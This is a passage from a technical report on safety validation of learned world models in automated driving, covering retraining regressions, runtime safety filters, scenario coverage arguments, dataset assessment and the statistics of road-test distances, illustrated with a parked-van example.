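$$F_{k+1} = 0.05\,F_k + 0.005\,(10{,}100 - F_k),$$

which settles at about 53. From then on, each round replaces about 50 old failures with 50 new ones.

The developers can see the 50 newly broken scenarios move from area 1 to area 2. Retraining also affects scenarios that nobody has tested. If it breaks 0.5% of a million untested scenarios that the old model would have handled, 5,000 scenarios move from area 4 to area 3 unnoticed. Retraining will also repair some scenarios in area 3, but the developers cannot count how many untested scenarios it breaks or repairs.

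*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. The *negative flip rate* (NFR) is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. In the example above, it is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{50}{10{,}100} \approx 0.5\%.$$

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains how negative flips happen in image classifiers. An update slightly shifts the boundaries between categories, which can turn even a confident correct answer into a wrong one.

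Driving studies mostly report total scores. A drop in the total gives only a minimum for the number of negative flips (tests that the old model passed and the new one fails), because improvements on other tests offset some of them. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a driving model that succeeded in 55.09% of simulated tests after two passes of reinforcement learning. Further passes reduced this to 45.12%, so at least 9.97% of the tests went from success to failure. The paper attributes the decline to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new data overwrites what a network learned earlier.

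Gong and colleagues found a similar decline when they retrained their planner only on the newest corrections. Their full method also replays corrections from earlier rounds.

| Round | Overall score, newest corrections only | Overall score, with replay | Collision score, with replay | Progress score, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.67 | 60.67 | 75.55 | 94.81 |
| 1 | 71.29 | 71.64 | 91.36 | 74.68 |
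| 2 | 75.37 | 78.63 | 91.54 | 87.78 |
| 3 | 76.12 | 80.70 | 94.85 | 88.87 |
| 4 | 79.51 | 83.00 | 94.49 | 90.16 |
| 5 | 76.17 | 83.52 | 93.20 | 91.80 |

Replay prevented the drop in the fifth round. But the collision score peaked in the third round and then fell by 1.65 points while the overall score kept rising. A developer who watched only the overall score would have released the fifth version without noticing this decline.

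The choice of retraining cases also affects whether retraining helps. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) retrained the same driving model on two sets of difficult situations. Both versions still completed every run on the training track. One set improved results on every other track where the original model had ever succeeded, but the other lowered the success rate on one track from 70% to 57.29%. In *LaWanle* (2026), fine-tuning brought no measurable gain on 57 simulated turns, and each fine-tuned version ended 6 to 11 of them off the road, compared with 1 for the control.

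None of these experiments retrained a world model inside a planner, so the 0.5% in the example is still invented. The measured declines are larger, but they come from research prototypes. A manufacturer would presumably reject an update that failed a tenth more of its tests, while smaller regressions are harder to catch.

### What regression tests can restore

ISO's 2019 text calls for retesting known hazardous triggers on every release, and for regression tests of unchanged functions that depend on a modified one. Developers may reduce the scope of this testing with a proper rationale. Reducing it is reasonable for a system built from separate modules, but retraining a network can change any of its outputs, so leaving out any of its tests is hard to justify.

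A corrected model has to be compared with its previous version test by test. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), on regression testing of learned world models, describes a fault whose correction moved accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, so a pass mark based on accuracy would have accepted both versions. The paper proposes running every test under several fixed configurations and recording how each outcome changes between versions. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) adds a way to check whether a repair is more than superficial. It turns one failure into a family of related scenarios and uses evidence from the runs to distinguish a recurrence of the original mechanism from an unrelated failure that looks similar.

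Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) mixes new correction data with the original training data in a ratio of 7 to 3. However, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* warns that protecting a classifier's earlier answers can leave it undertrained on new categories. In the parked van example, the equivalent would be a model that still predicts adults well but has learned too little about children.

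Regression tests can restore confidence in how the model handles the scenarios they contain. For other scenarios, they support only a statistical claim. If the retrained model passes all 10,000 tests in a random sample of scenarios the old model could handle, the developers can be 95% confident that retraining broke no more than about 0.03% of such scenarios. Real test collections are rarely random, because developers fill them with past failures. If the developers train several versions and keep the one that passes, the results will overstate how well that version performs, so they should hold some tests back until they have chosen a version.

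### Restricting the function or handing over control

A restriction avoids these problems because it does not change the network. If the car did not drive itself at dusk, the expected number of collisions in the parked-van example would fall to 0.85 or less. A narrower restriction would limit the car to 20 km/h beside parked vehicles, so that it could stop in time for the pedestrian whatever the world model predicted. With two parked vehicles per kilometre and 40 metres of slow driving at each, this limit would add about seven seconds to a kilometre that otherwise takes 90 seconds, ignoring braking and accelerating.

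Restrictions also suit failures that are rare across the fleet but certain to occur in one place. ISO's 2019 text gives the example of a structure at which an emergency braking system always brakes excessively. A low average risk does not make the failure acceptable, and the developers could exclude that road.

However, the car has to recognise when the restriction applies. It can detect dusk with a light sensor, but it cannot slow down specifically for children in coats about as bright as the van's bumper if its perception system misses those children.

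Handing control to the driver works for conditions that develop slowly, such as a snowstorm that blinds the sensors over time. ISO requires the handover to be controllable and to add no risk of its own. In the parked-van example, the pedestrian appears less than a second before the car reaches the crossing point, and a driver who has been reading cannot take over in that time. At automation level 4 and above, the system must perform the fallback itself and bring the car to what ISO calls a *minimal risk condition*, for instance by stopping at the roadside. Something in the car must first detect that the model has become unreliable.

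### A safety filter that measures the model's error

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built such a detector for robots. Their filter uses a learned *safety value* $V(z)$ for each internal state $z$ of the world model. The value is the smallest safety margin the robot would later reach if it acted as safely as possible from that state. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. Because the filter learns these values from the world model's own rollouts, they can be too high when the model is wrong. The filter therefore corrects them during operation:

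1. **Measure the error.** The world model predicts the next internal state $\hat{z}_t$. When new camera images arrive, the encoder computes the state $z_t$ from them, and the filter records the distance $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$.
2. **Set a margin for error.** The filter chooses a radius $q$ from the errors recorded so far, aiming for about one error in five to exceed it. If errors exceed the radius more often than that, the radius grows. Earlier calibration runs set an upper limit $q_{\max}$, and the filter starts at this limit because it has no data yet.
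3. **Look for the worst case.** The world model predicts the state $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ that the proposed action would lead to. The filter then searches all states within the radius for the lowest safety value:

$$\bar{V} = \min_{z} V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le \min(q, q_{\max}).$$

4. **Override if necessary.** If $\bar{V}$ is at or below a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead.

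Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.15. While errors are small, the worst nearby state might have a value of 0.35, so the robot continues. If the errors grow and the wider search finds a state with a value of 0.10, the safety policy takes over, even though the prediction has not changed.

Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simple simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle. The car crashed with each of the three other filters in the comparison.

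They also tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, they replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recorded throws with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. In normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failing throws. When the world model received delayed camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many as the best of the others. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the roughly 67 available.

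Cao and Bansal tested filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the model's timing and observations, their new filter completed the most tasks. UNISafe, a more cautious competing filter, had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot before it finished the task. Unlike a stalled arm, a car that stops without reason in moving traffic may cause a collision.

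The filter's mathematical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it does not limit collisions. With the settings for the simulated arm and a run of 100 steps, the formula allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of steps, and those steps could be the dangerous ones. Even this bound holds with only 95% probability.

The filter's main problem in the parked van case is that it reacts to errors only after they appear. It could help on a slippery road, where the car's motion starts to differ from the prediction as soon as the tyres slip. It could not help with a pedestrian hidden behind the van, because the prediction and the camera images both show an empty street, and the measured error stays small until the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead.

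### What each uncertainty method assumes

Other methods, such as out-of-distribution detection, estimate uncertainty before an error becomes visible. One method is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors on a calibration set to calculate a margin that a new error should rarely exceed. Cao and Bansal use an adaptive version that keeps updating the margin.

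| Method | Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Models that are wrong are wrong in different ways | Every model has learned dry-road grip, so all agree on a stopping distance that is too short |
| Out-of-distribution detection | The model fails on unfamiliar inputs and works on familiar ones | The street looks ordinary, but a child is behind the van |
| Conformal prediction | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Developers calibrate in summer and the car drives in winter |
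| Adaptive conformal prediction | The car learns the true outcome soon after each prediction, and before any harm | The first visible error is the pedestrian in front of the car |

*Exchangeable* means that shuffling the new cases among the calibration cases would not change their joint probability. A safety filter can itself violate this assumption because, as Cao and Bansal point out, its recovery manoeuvres lead to situations that may be absent from the calibration runs. The adaptive version can do without exchangeability only if the radius may grow without limit. Cao and Bansal set an upper limit on the radius, so their version needs the assumption again.

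Disagreement among predictions can reveal that a model has learned too little, but it is a poor guide to whether what the model has learned still holds. Hansen and Wang found that the spread among repeated predictions from one model was a good indicator of its errors. They tested sequences from familiar tasks, where errors tended to occur in situations with little training data. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and UNISafe, which relies on it, failed to prevent a crash. The model had plenty of data on the car's position there, but the physics had changed. This difference in the cause of the errors probably explains the conflicting results.

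### When a check shares the model's blind spot

The SOTIF standard distinguishes a *single-point* functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour, from a *multiple-point* one, which does so only together with an insufficiency in another element. Adding a check on the model is meant to turn a single-point insufficiency into a multiple-point one. This helps less the more often the model and the check fail together.

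Suppose, in the parked-van example, that the world model misses 1 in 20 children at dusk and that a separate check also misses 1 in 20. If the misses are independent, both fail in 1 encounter in 400, and the expected total falls from 2.85 collisions to 0.95, just under the limit. If the check is equally accurate but half of its misses occur in encounters the world model also misses, both fail in 1 encounter in 40, and the total falls only to 1.85, which is over the limit.

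A check can share the weaknesses of the world model it monitors. If a second network is trained on the same recordings, its training data also contains too few children at dusk. A check trained on different data but using the same camera is still affected by the darkness. Another filter in Cao and Bansal's comparison, ACoFi, tests whether the learned safety values are consistent from one step to the next. In the slippery zone, its warning score stayed at zero for several steps because the values came from the same wrong model and were consistent with each other.

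Cao and Bansal's own filter is more independent because it compares predictions with new observations. But those observations pass through the world model's encoder, which also takes the model's prediction as an input. If the encoder misses a child at dusk, the predicted and observed states both show an empty street, and the filter measures almost no error.

A radar with separate software would not depend on daylight or on the encoder, but it may not detect a child behind a van either. The 20 km/h limit beside parked vehicles only requires the car to detect the van. The limit could still fail in the same situations as the world model if both relied on the same detector to find parked vehicles.

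Developers therefore have to measure joint failures directly, by running the model and the check on the same encounters. In the example, the joint failure rate for children at dusk must be below about 1 in 270. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 800 such encounters without a joint failure, and developers would have to repeat the test after retraining either component.

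## Arguing that the tested scenarios cover the road

Developers can test the model and its check only in the encounters they stage. To draw conclusions about other encounters on the road, they need a *coverage argument*, a reasoned claim that the tested scenarios represent the ODD well enough. They build this argument while planning and running the tests of known scenarios under clauses 9 and 10 of the SOTIF standard. Nobody can list every driving situation, so the tests have to cover the essential ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that a simple tree of categories is too crude to describe an ODD.

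### From a road to a list of tests

Engineers often start by describing the ODD in layers. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, use six: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. The team, from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, crosses these layers with 21 behaviours, eight for highways, eight for cities and five for depots. A behaviour $b$ under one choice of conditions $\omega$ gives a family of scenarios:

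$$S(b, \omega) = b \otimes \omega, \qquad \omega \in \Omega_1 \times \dots \times \Omega_6,$$

where $\Omega_i$ contains the possible settings of layer $i$, and $\otimes$ means only that the vehicle performs $b$ under those conditions.

The worked example is a lane change on a three-lane highway, at night, in rain, with a road friction coefficient of 0.6. Another vehicle cuts into the target lane when the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. To pass the test, the automated vehicle must keep a minimum time to collision, stay within a limit on sideways acceleration and settle in the centre of the lane within three seconds. The minimum time to collision is 20% longer than in good conditions, though this figure is illustrative.

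The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and covers disturbances to each, such as fog, a vehicle cutting in, or a crosswind. For disturbances from other vehicles, the association combines the type of road section, the car's own manoeuvre and the other vehicle's movement, which gives 58 combinations: 16 on ordinary stretches of road, 12 at merges, 12 at branches and 18 at intersections. The association checks the list against accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan.

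Each combination begins as a *functional* scenario, described in words. Engineers add ranges of speeds and distances to make it a *logical* scenario, then pick single values to make a *concrete* one that they can run. The ranges come from traffic data, weather statistics or legal limits. For example, if the authorities close a road when visibility falls below 50 metres, the tests need not include thicker fog. The association also recommends describing conditions by their physical effects, such as the weaker sensor signals and reduced grip caused by rain.

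ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) describes a similar process for limited-access highways. Developers set test objectives (including the criteria for ending the tests), define the relevant scenarios, identify the critical ones, choose concrete tests and evaluate the results. ISO 34502 links these steps to clauses 7, 9, 10 and 11 of the SOTIF standard.

Applied to the parked van, the layers might yield these ten factors, chosen here for illustration:

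| Layer | Factors to vary |
|---|---|
| Road geometry | Lane width |
| Road furniture and rules | Speed limit |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks |
| Moving objects | Type of parked vehicle, gap beside it, who steps out, walking speed |
| Environmental conditions | Light, visibility, road grip |
| Digital information | None |

### What pairwise coverage promises

If each factor has five values, the number of combinations is

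$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

At 30 seconds per test, a thousand simulators running in real time could run all of them in about three and a half days. With 20 factors, they would need about 90,000 years, and the van is only one of many situations.

A common compromise is *pairwise coverage*, in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests have to include

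$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

pairs of values. One test contains 45 of them. At least 25 tests are necessary, because light and road grip alone have 25 combinations, and fewer than 50 well-chosen tests are enough. Pairwise coverage also provides a stopping rule: testing ends once every possible pair has appeared and the developers have dealt with every failure. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects pairwise coverage of an AI component's operating conditions, according to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*.

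If two values together always cause a failure, a pairwise set of tests will expose it. Failures that need three values are another matter. There are

$$\binom{10}{3} \times 5^3 = 120 \times 125 = 15{,}000$$

triples, and 50 tests contain at most 6,000 of them. A failure that needs one particular triple, such as a low sun, a white van and a wet road, would therefore escape at least 60% of the time, if every triple is equally likely to be the dangerous one. Covering all the triples takes at least 125 tests. Of the 131,250 combinations of four values, 50 tests contain at most 8%.

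Pairwise testing can also miss a failure that needs only two values if the failure is intermittent. "Child" and "dusk" are both on the list, so at least one test must combine them. But in the invented clause 7 table, the planner fails in only 1 in 20 such encounters, so it has a 95% chance of passing a single test. The developers could then mark the pair as covered, even though it accounts for 70% of the expected collisions. They would need 59 independent tests of that pair for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

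### Slowing down before anyone appears

A coverage argument also depends on which scenarios count as fair tests. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association evaluates only accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An accident is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it, so engineers simulate such a driver to find where accidents stop being preventable.

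At 40 km/h, the car in the parked-van example needs 14.4 metres to stop, and the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead. If the simulated driver has the same reaction time and brakes as the car, and maintains speed until the pedestrian is visible, the collision is unpreventable and excluded from the evaluation. If the driver slows down for the van in advance, the collision is preventable and the car has to avoid it.

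The Japanese framework includes scenarios with obstructed views but leaves out "pre-critical" conditions, in which a danger is only latent, such as a vehicle ahead whose load looks likely to fall. It omits them because the association regards anticipating such dangers as a matter of competition between manufacturers. A van with an empty-looking space behind it seems to be another such condition. But the planner needs the world model to decide whether to slow down there, and a collision caused by failing to slow down still counts towards the risk under the SOTIF standard. Developers who adopt the framework's list of scenarios would have to add their own tests of anticipation.

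### Two scenes in the same cell

Testing a few values from a range works well when physics determines the result. If a car with a fixed braking rule stops for a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead, it will also stop for the same pedestrian at 20 metres, all else being equal, so one test also covers longer distances. This reasoning can fail for a neural network, which may recognise the pedestrian at 15 and 25 metres but not at 20.

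ISO acknowledges this limit in ISO 34502. The standard starts from the scenarios and considers only general physical limits of the system, such as a sensor's field of view. It leaves the limits of a particular machine learning algorithm to a separate analysis of the system. Developers and regulators can therefore reuse the same scenarios for many systems, but the scenarios contain no information about where a particular world model is weak.

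Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a network has an operating domain of its own. People describe a street by its layout, weather and road users, while the network processes arrays of numbers. The network may easily handle fog that is difficult for a person, yet struggle with a scene that looks ordinary. One detector they tried mistook street art on a building for a bus. They warn that relying too heavily on human categories creates false confidence, and that adding edge cases or training data at best closes a few more gaps. They would rather examine the network itself to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

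*Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) makes a related distinction between what is unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle and to a machine learning model inside it, using pedestrians in a busy city as an example. The right-hand column, which is original to this report, applies the distinction to the parked van.

| Viewpoint | Madala and Do's example of an unknown | Parked-van equivalent |
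|---|---|---|
| Model | Clothing that was absent from the training data | A child's coat about as bright as the van's bumper |
| Vehicle | A pedestrian detected by the laser scanner but ignored because the cameras have priority | A child detected by radar but absent from the rollout |
| Engineers | A reflective costume that nobody anticipated | The link between the coat and the misprediction |

The engineers, the model and the vehicle have different sets of unknowns. A second sensor can detect what one model misses, so a gap in the model need not be a gap in the vehicle. A model can also generalise correctly to a situation that no engineer considered. Madala and Do give a reasoned example rather than an experiment, but it shows an ambiguity in the standard's four areas, which depend on what the developers know. Once the "child at dusk" test has been passed, the scenario looks like area 1,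 even though failures when the child wears certain coats are still in area 3.

This also limits the value of repeating tests. Suppose the developers run the 59 tests of children at dusk but use the same simulated child in the same coat each time. If the model's failures depend on the coat, and this coat doesn't cause one, the model will pass all 59 tests. The tests are independent only if the developers also vary properties that are not on their list.

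A world model adds a further difficulty, because it has to predict the outcome of every trajectory that the planner compares. With 1,024 candidates, as in RFWorld, the ten factors lead to

$$5^{10} \times 1{,}024 = 10^{10}$$

combinations of scene and action. A passed driving test shows that the chosen trajectory was safe in that scene. It does not show that the forecasts for the other 1,023 were right, and a small change in the scene could make the planner choose one of them.

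### Coverage of the training data

Developers can measure coverage over the training data, since the network learned its behaviour from it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for this in line with ISO/PAS 8800, with safety analyses to identify hazards caused by gaps in the data. Such work usually separates *completeness* (whether the required combinations are present) from *representativeness* (whether they occur as often as they should).

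Stefani and colleagues tested measures of representativeness on simulated aircraft encounters. One of them, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, compares the intended share $P(x)$ of each category with its actual share $Q(x)$ in the data:

$$D = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

A value of 0 means a perfect match. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but stress that these are guidelines, not regulatory limits.

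Children at dusk make up 2% of the encounters in the parked-van example. The following table, calculated for this report with natural logarithms, applies the measure to a dataset of 100,000 encounters divided into children at dusk and everything else.

| Children at dusk in the data | Divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the correct number) | 0 | Excellent |
| 200 | 0.03 | Excellent |
| 20 | 0.07 | Good |
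| 0 | 0.18 | Moderate |

A dataset with only a tenth of the necessary examples would still get the top rating, because the measure gives little weight to rare categories, however dangerous they are. Developers may want far more than 2,000 examples of the group that causes most of the collisions, which would make the data less representative but more useful.

Stefani and colleagues also check each factor separately. A dataset can have the right share of children and the right share of dusk scenes without containing a single child at dusk. Their later pairwise completeness check would find that gap, but not a missing combination of three values.

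Even if a dataset is complete, the network may not have learned everything in it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector whose training settings maximise its overall score but leave it unable to recognise one sign, even though that sign is within the ODD.

### Coverage inside the network

Another reply is to measure the distance between scenes using the world model's internal states $z$. Developers could pass every test scene through the model's encoder and look for regions of $z$ that no test has reached. Two scenes from the same cell of the engineers' table might be far apart in $z$, and each would then need its own test.

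Developers could try several geometric measures of coverage that Stefani and colleagues review. A *convex hull* is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the samples. It counts any hole inside it as covered, so new tests there don't raise the score, and it becomes impractical in many dimensions. Drawing a sphere around each sample can produce a coverage above 100%, depending on the radius. Estimating the density of the samples is more promising because it can reveal where they are sparse.

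Hansen and Wang's results suggest that sparse regions are worth finding, but those regions would not include failures like the one in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, where only the physics had changed.

The number of regions is also enormous. WoTE's smallest grid has 64 cells. Even if each cell could take only two values, far fewer than in the real system, the grid would have $2^{64}$ possible states, or about 18 billion billion. Most of these would not correspond to any real street, but nobody has a list of those that do.

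A more basic objection is that the encoder may give the same internal state to a van with a child behind it and a van with nobody there. A test without the child would then count as covering the case with the child. Latent coverage can reveal differences between scenes that engineers grouped together, but only if the network represents those differences. Retraining also changes the internal states, so developers would have to measure coverage again for each version.

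*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the operating conditions from data, in a form that engineers can interpret. This could correct categories whose boundaries engineers set wrongly. The new boundary would still describe only where the data lie, so developers would also have to test whether the model works everywhere inside it.

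### The Warwick proposal

WMG, a department at the University of Warwick, and the driving-software company Wayve have developed a method for assessing datasets called OASISS ("ODD-based AI Safety in Autonomous Systems"). The UN's working party on automated vehicles received it in September 2025 as WMG's *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, also lists the proposal for a meeting of the UN's informal group on AI that October.

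Assessors first check whether the data are complete, including for conditions outside the ODD. If a car will drive in London but its developers have excluded snow from the ODD, the data should still contain snow, because it sometimes snows there and the car must respond safely. Assessors then check whether the data are representative, for instance by comparing the rainfall in the data with the rainfall where the car will operate. If the data fall short, the developers can submit an *acceptability argument*, with evidence that the system is safe despite the gap.

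MATT3R, a company that sells driving data, says in *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy* that the method also scores "micro-parameters", such as the reflectivity of clothing, and checks conditions jointly. That would help with the child's coat, but only if someone had listed its brightness as a parameter.

The method's first two steps assess data rather than driving. Evidence about the system's behaviour is part of the acceptability argument, which the developers need only where the data fall short. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) therefore claims too much when it presents the method as a way to determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough for the road.

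The data for a world model could also cover every scene but lack some of the actions a driver might take. A collection of careful driving might contain every combination of coat, light and van but no fast passes, and a check of scenes alone would not reveal the gap. An assessment suited to world models would have to count combinations of scene and action, including those that end in a collision.

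### Checking against fleet logs

Engineers can check all these lists against recorded driving, which contains things they forgot to include. Shinde and colleagues suggest labelling each segment of a fleet's logs with the behaviour it required and the conditions at the time, then calculating which combinations the fleet has met. They leave this for future work and know of no public metric for how well a set of scenarios covers the required behaviours. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2024) offers a method, StreetWise, that uses real-world driving to estimate how often each scenario occurs and how complete the collection of scenarios is. Such statistical estimates of what remains unseen are a separate kind of evidence.

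Driving logs are most useful for finding mistakes in the list of scenario categories. If one segment in a hundred fits no category, the categories need revision. Developers could also run the encoder over the logs and look for internal states that are common on the road but far from those produced by any test. Neither check would prove that the tests are sufficient. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association objects that coverage based on recorded data depends on how much data has accumulated, and that public recordings often lack the information needed to explain a perception error.

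Dividing a rare case into finer categories soon leaves few recordings in each. Under the assumptions of the parked-van example, a fleet meets a child stepping out at dusk once every 250,000 kilometres, or 40 times in 10 million kilometres. If the developers distinguished five levels of coat brightness and five colours of van, they would have fewer than two recordings per combination on average.

Some relevant passes would also go unrecognised. If a child stayed behind the van, the recording might look the same as one of an empty street.

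## Estimating the risk of scenarios nobody has tested

Driving logs can reveal kinds of scenarios that developers forgot, but they do not measure the risk from scenarios that are missing from both the logs and the tests. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires developers to show that this risk meets the acceptance criteria. Recommended methods include exploring real-world scenarios and testing a fleet over a long period.

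In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard's binding "shall" statements are few and abstract, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow developers to evaluate every risk qualitatively. If the acceptance criterion is a number, though, such as a maximum rate of injuries per kilometre, developers need a numerical estimate of the risk to compare with it.

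Driving a test fleet on representative roads can provide an estimate of the risk from untested scenarios, because the fleet encounters unlisted scenarios about as often as customers' cars will. These encounters count towards the estimate even if nobody recognises or names the scenario. A list of scenarios cannot provide this estimate because it omits the unknown ones.

### Driving without an event

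Suppose that hazardous events happen independently of each other at a constant rate of $r$ per kilometre. On a very short stretch of $\delta$ kilometres, the chance of no event is $1 - r\delta$. A drive of $n$ kilometres consists of $n/\delta$ such stretches, so the chance of completing it without an event is

$$(1 - r\delta)^{n/\delta} \to e^{-rn} \quad \text{as } \delta \to 0.$$

Developers choose $n$ so that a car with an unacceptable rate would rarely pass. For a confidence level $C$, a car exactly at the limit may pass with a probability of at most $1 - C$, which gives

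$$e^{-rn} = 1 - C, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-C)\right)}{r}.$$

For a rate of $10^{-8}$ per kilometre and a confidence of 95%, the required distance is $\ln(20)/10^{-8}$, or about 300 million kilometres. A hundred test cars that each drove 100,000 kilometres a year would need 30 years to cover it. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard does not set a confidence level. At 63% the distance would be about 100 million kilometres, and at 99% about 460 million.

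A good car can fail this test. If its true event rate is a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of at least one event in 300 million kilometres. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the limit. After a failure, the developers cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because every extension gives a car that exceeds the limit another chance to pass by luck. They can allow for one event if they decide to before the test starts, but the required distance then rises to about 474 million kilometres.

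The 95% means that a bad car would pass at most 5% of the time, not that a car that has passed is 95% likely to be good. To calculate how likely a car is to be good, developers need Bayesian statistics, in which they start from an assumed distribution of possible rates (the *prior*) and update it with the test results. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, the required distance is again 300 million kilometres. With Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, it is about 190 million. This reduction comes only from the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted method for justifying another one.

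### Dividing the risk into factors

Most hazardous behaviour harms nobody, so developers can shorten the test by counting the behaviour instead of the harm. Betschinske and colleagues describe a formula from the standard's annex for doing this:

$$A_H = R_{HB} \cdot P(E \mid HB) \cdot P(C \mid E) \cdot P(S \mid C).$$

Here $A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm, and $R_{HB}$ is the rate of hazardous behaviour that would produce it. The other factors are the probabilities that the situation allows harm ($E$), that nobody can control the situation ($C$), and that the result is severe enough to count ($S$).

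As an example with invented numbers, suppose a world model sometimes predicts a collision that would not happen, and the planner brakes hard for no reason. Needless braking may cause at most one injury per 100 million kilometres. Another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 10% of those, and 25% of the collisions injure somebody. The tolerable rate of needless braking is then

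$$R_{HB} = \frac{10^{-8}}{0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.25} = 2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per km}.$$

Betschinske and colleagues also describe how to split the rate of the hazardous behaviour itself into the rate of a precursor and the chance that the precursor leads to the behaviour. In their example, an emergency braking system wrongly predicts a collision, and its decision logic may or may not intervene. Similarly, a world model may wrongly predict a collision, and the planner may or may not brake. If the planner brakes hard for one false collision prediction in 20, a limit of one such braking per 500,000 kilometres allows one false prediction per 25,000 kilometres.

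| What the testers count | Tolerable rate | Distance without an event, at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries from needless braking | 1 per 100 million km | 300 million km |
| Needless hard braking | 1 per 500,000 km | 1.5 million km |
| False collision predictions | 1 per 25,000 km | 75,000 km |

The last row makes the test look much shorter than it is, because the developers also have to prove the figure of one in 20. If each of the two estimates has 95% confidence, the combined result has only 90%. To keep 95% overall, they could use 97.5% for each, which raises the distance to about 92,000 kilometres and requires 72 false predictions without any hard braking. A car that met the limit would need to drive at least 1.8 million kilometres, on average, to produce 72 false predictions, which is longer than the test in the second row. This approach therefore shortens the test only if the false predictions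 come from another source, such as recordings from earlier vehicles. The developers would then have to show that the new system makes the same kinds of false predictions on those recordings.

### Where the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one is conditional on all those before it. Putze and colleagues note that the standard's formula omits some of these conditions. For example, it makes severity depend only on controllability. In the example above, the 20% chance of a car close behind might come from general traffic data. If the world model makes most of its false predictions in dense city traffic, the right figure could be 80%, which would raise the 1.5 million kilometres to 6 million. How hard the car brakes also affects both the following driver's chance of avoiding a collision and the severity of the collision.

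The factors can also depend on the automated system. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice plates falling from a truck. The chance of driving behind a truck depends on where the system operates and which routes it chooses, so a figure measured with human drivers may not apply to it.

The formula also covers only one kind of hazardous behaviour. An injury can have several causes, and Putze and colleagues therefore add up all combinations of a triggering condition $T$, a hazardous behaviour $B$ and a hazardous event $E$ that can lead to the harm $H$:

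$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T).$$

This corrects the missing conditions, but the sum includes only combinations that somebody has identified, so an unknown trigger adds nothing to it, however dangerous. The inequality is therefore more useful for known scenarios than for clause 11. Counting needless braking on the road covers every trigger, listed or not, while counting false collision predictions would miss needless braking with another cause, such as a planner that fails to select one of two trajectories.

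Engineers can also shorten the test by using near misses. They measure how close the car comes to a collision on ordinary drives, fit a distribution to the most extreme values and extrapolate to actual collisions. Betschinske and colleagues consider this method, called *extreme value analysis*, promising, and cite studies in which it gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics after far less driving. It works if collisions are the far end of the same distribution as near misses. A car whose world model detects most children but misses those in one kind of coat might have few near misses before its first collision. Betschinske and colleagues found no method that could fully replace road testing.

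### The chance that the next event is new

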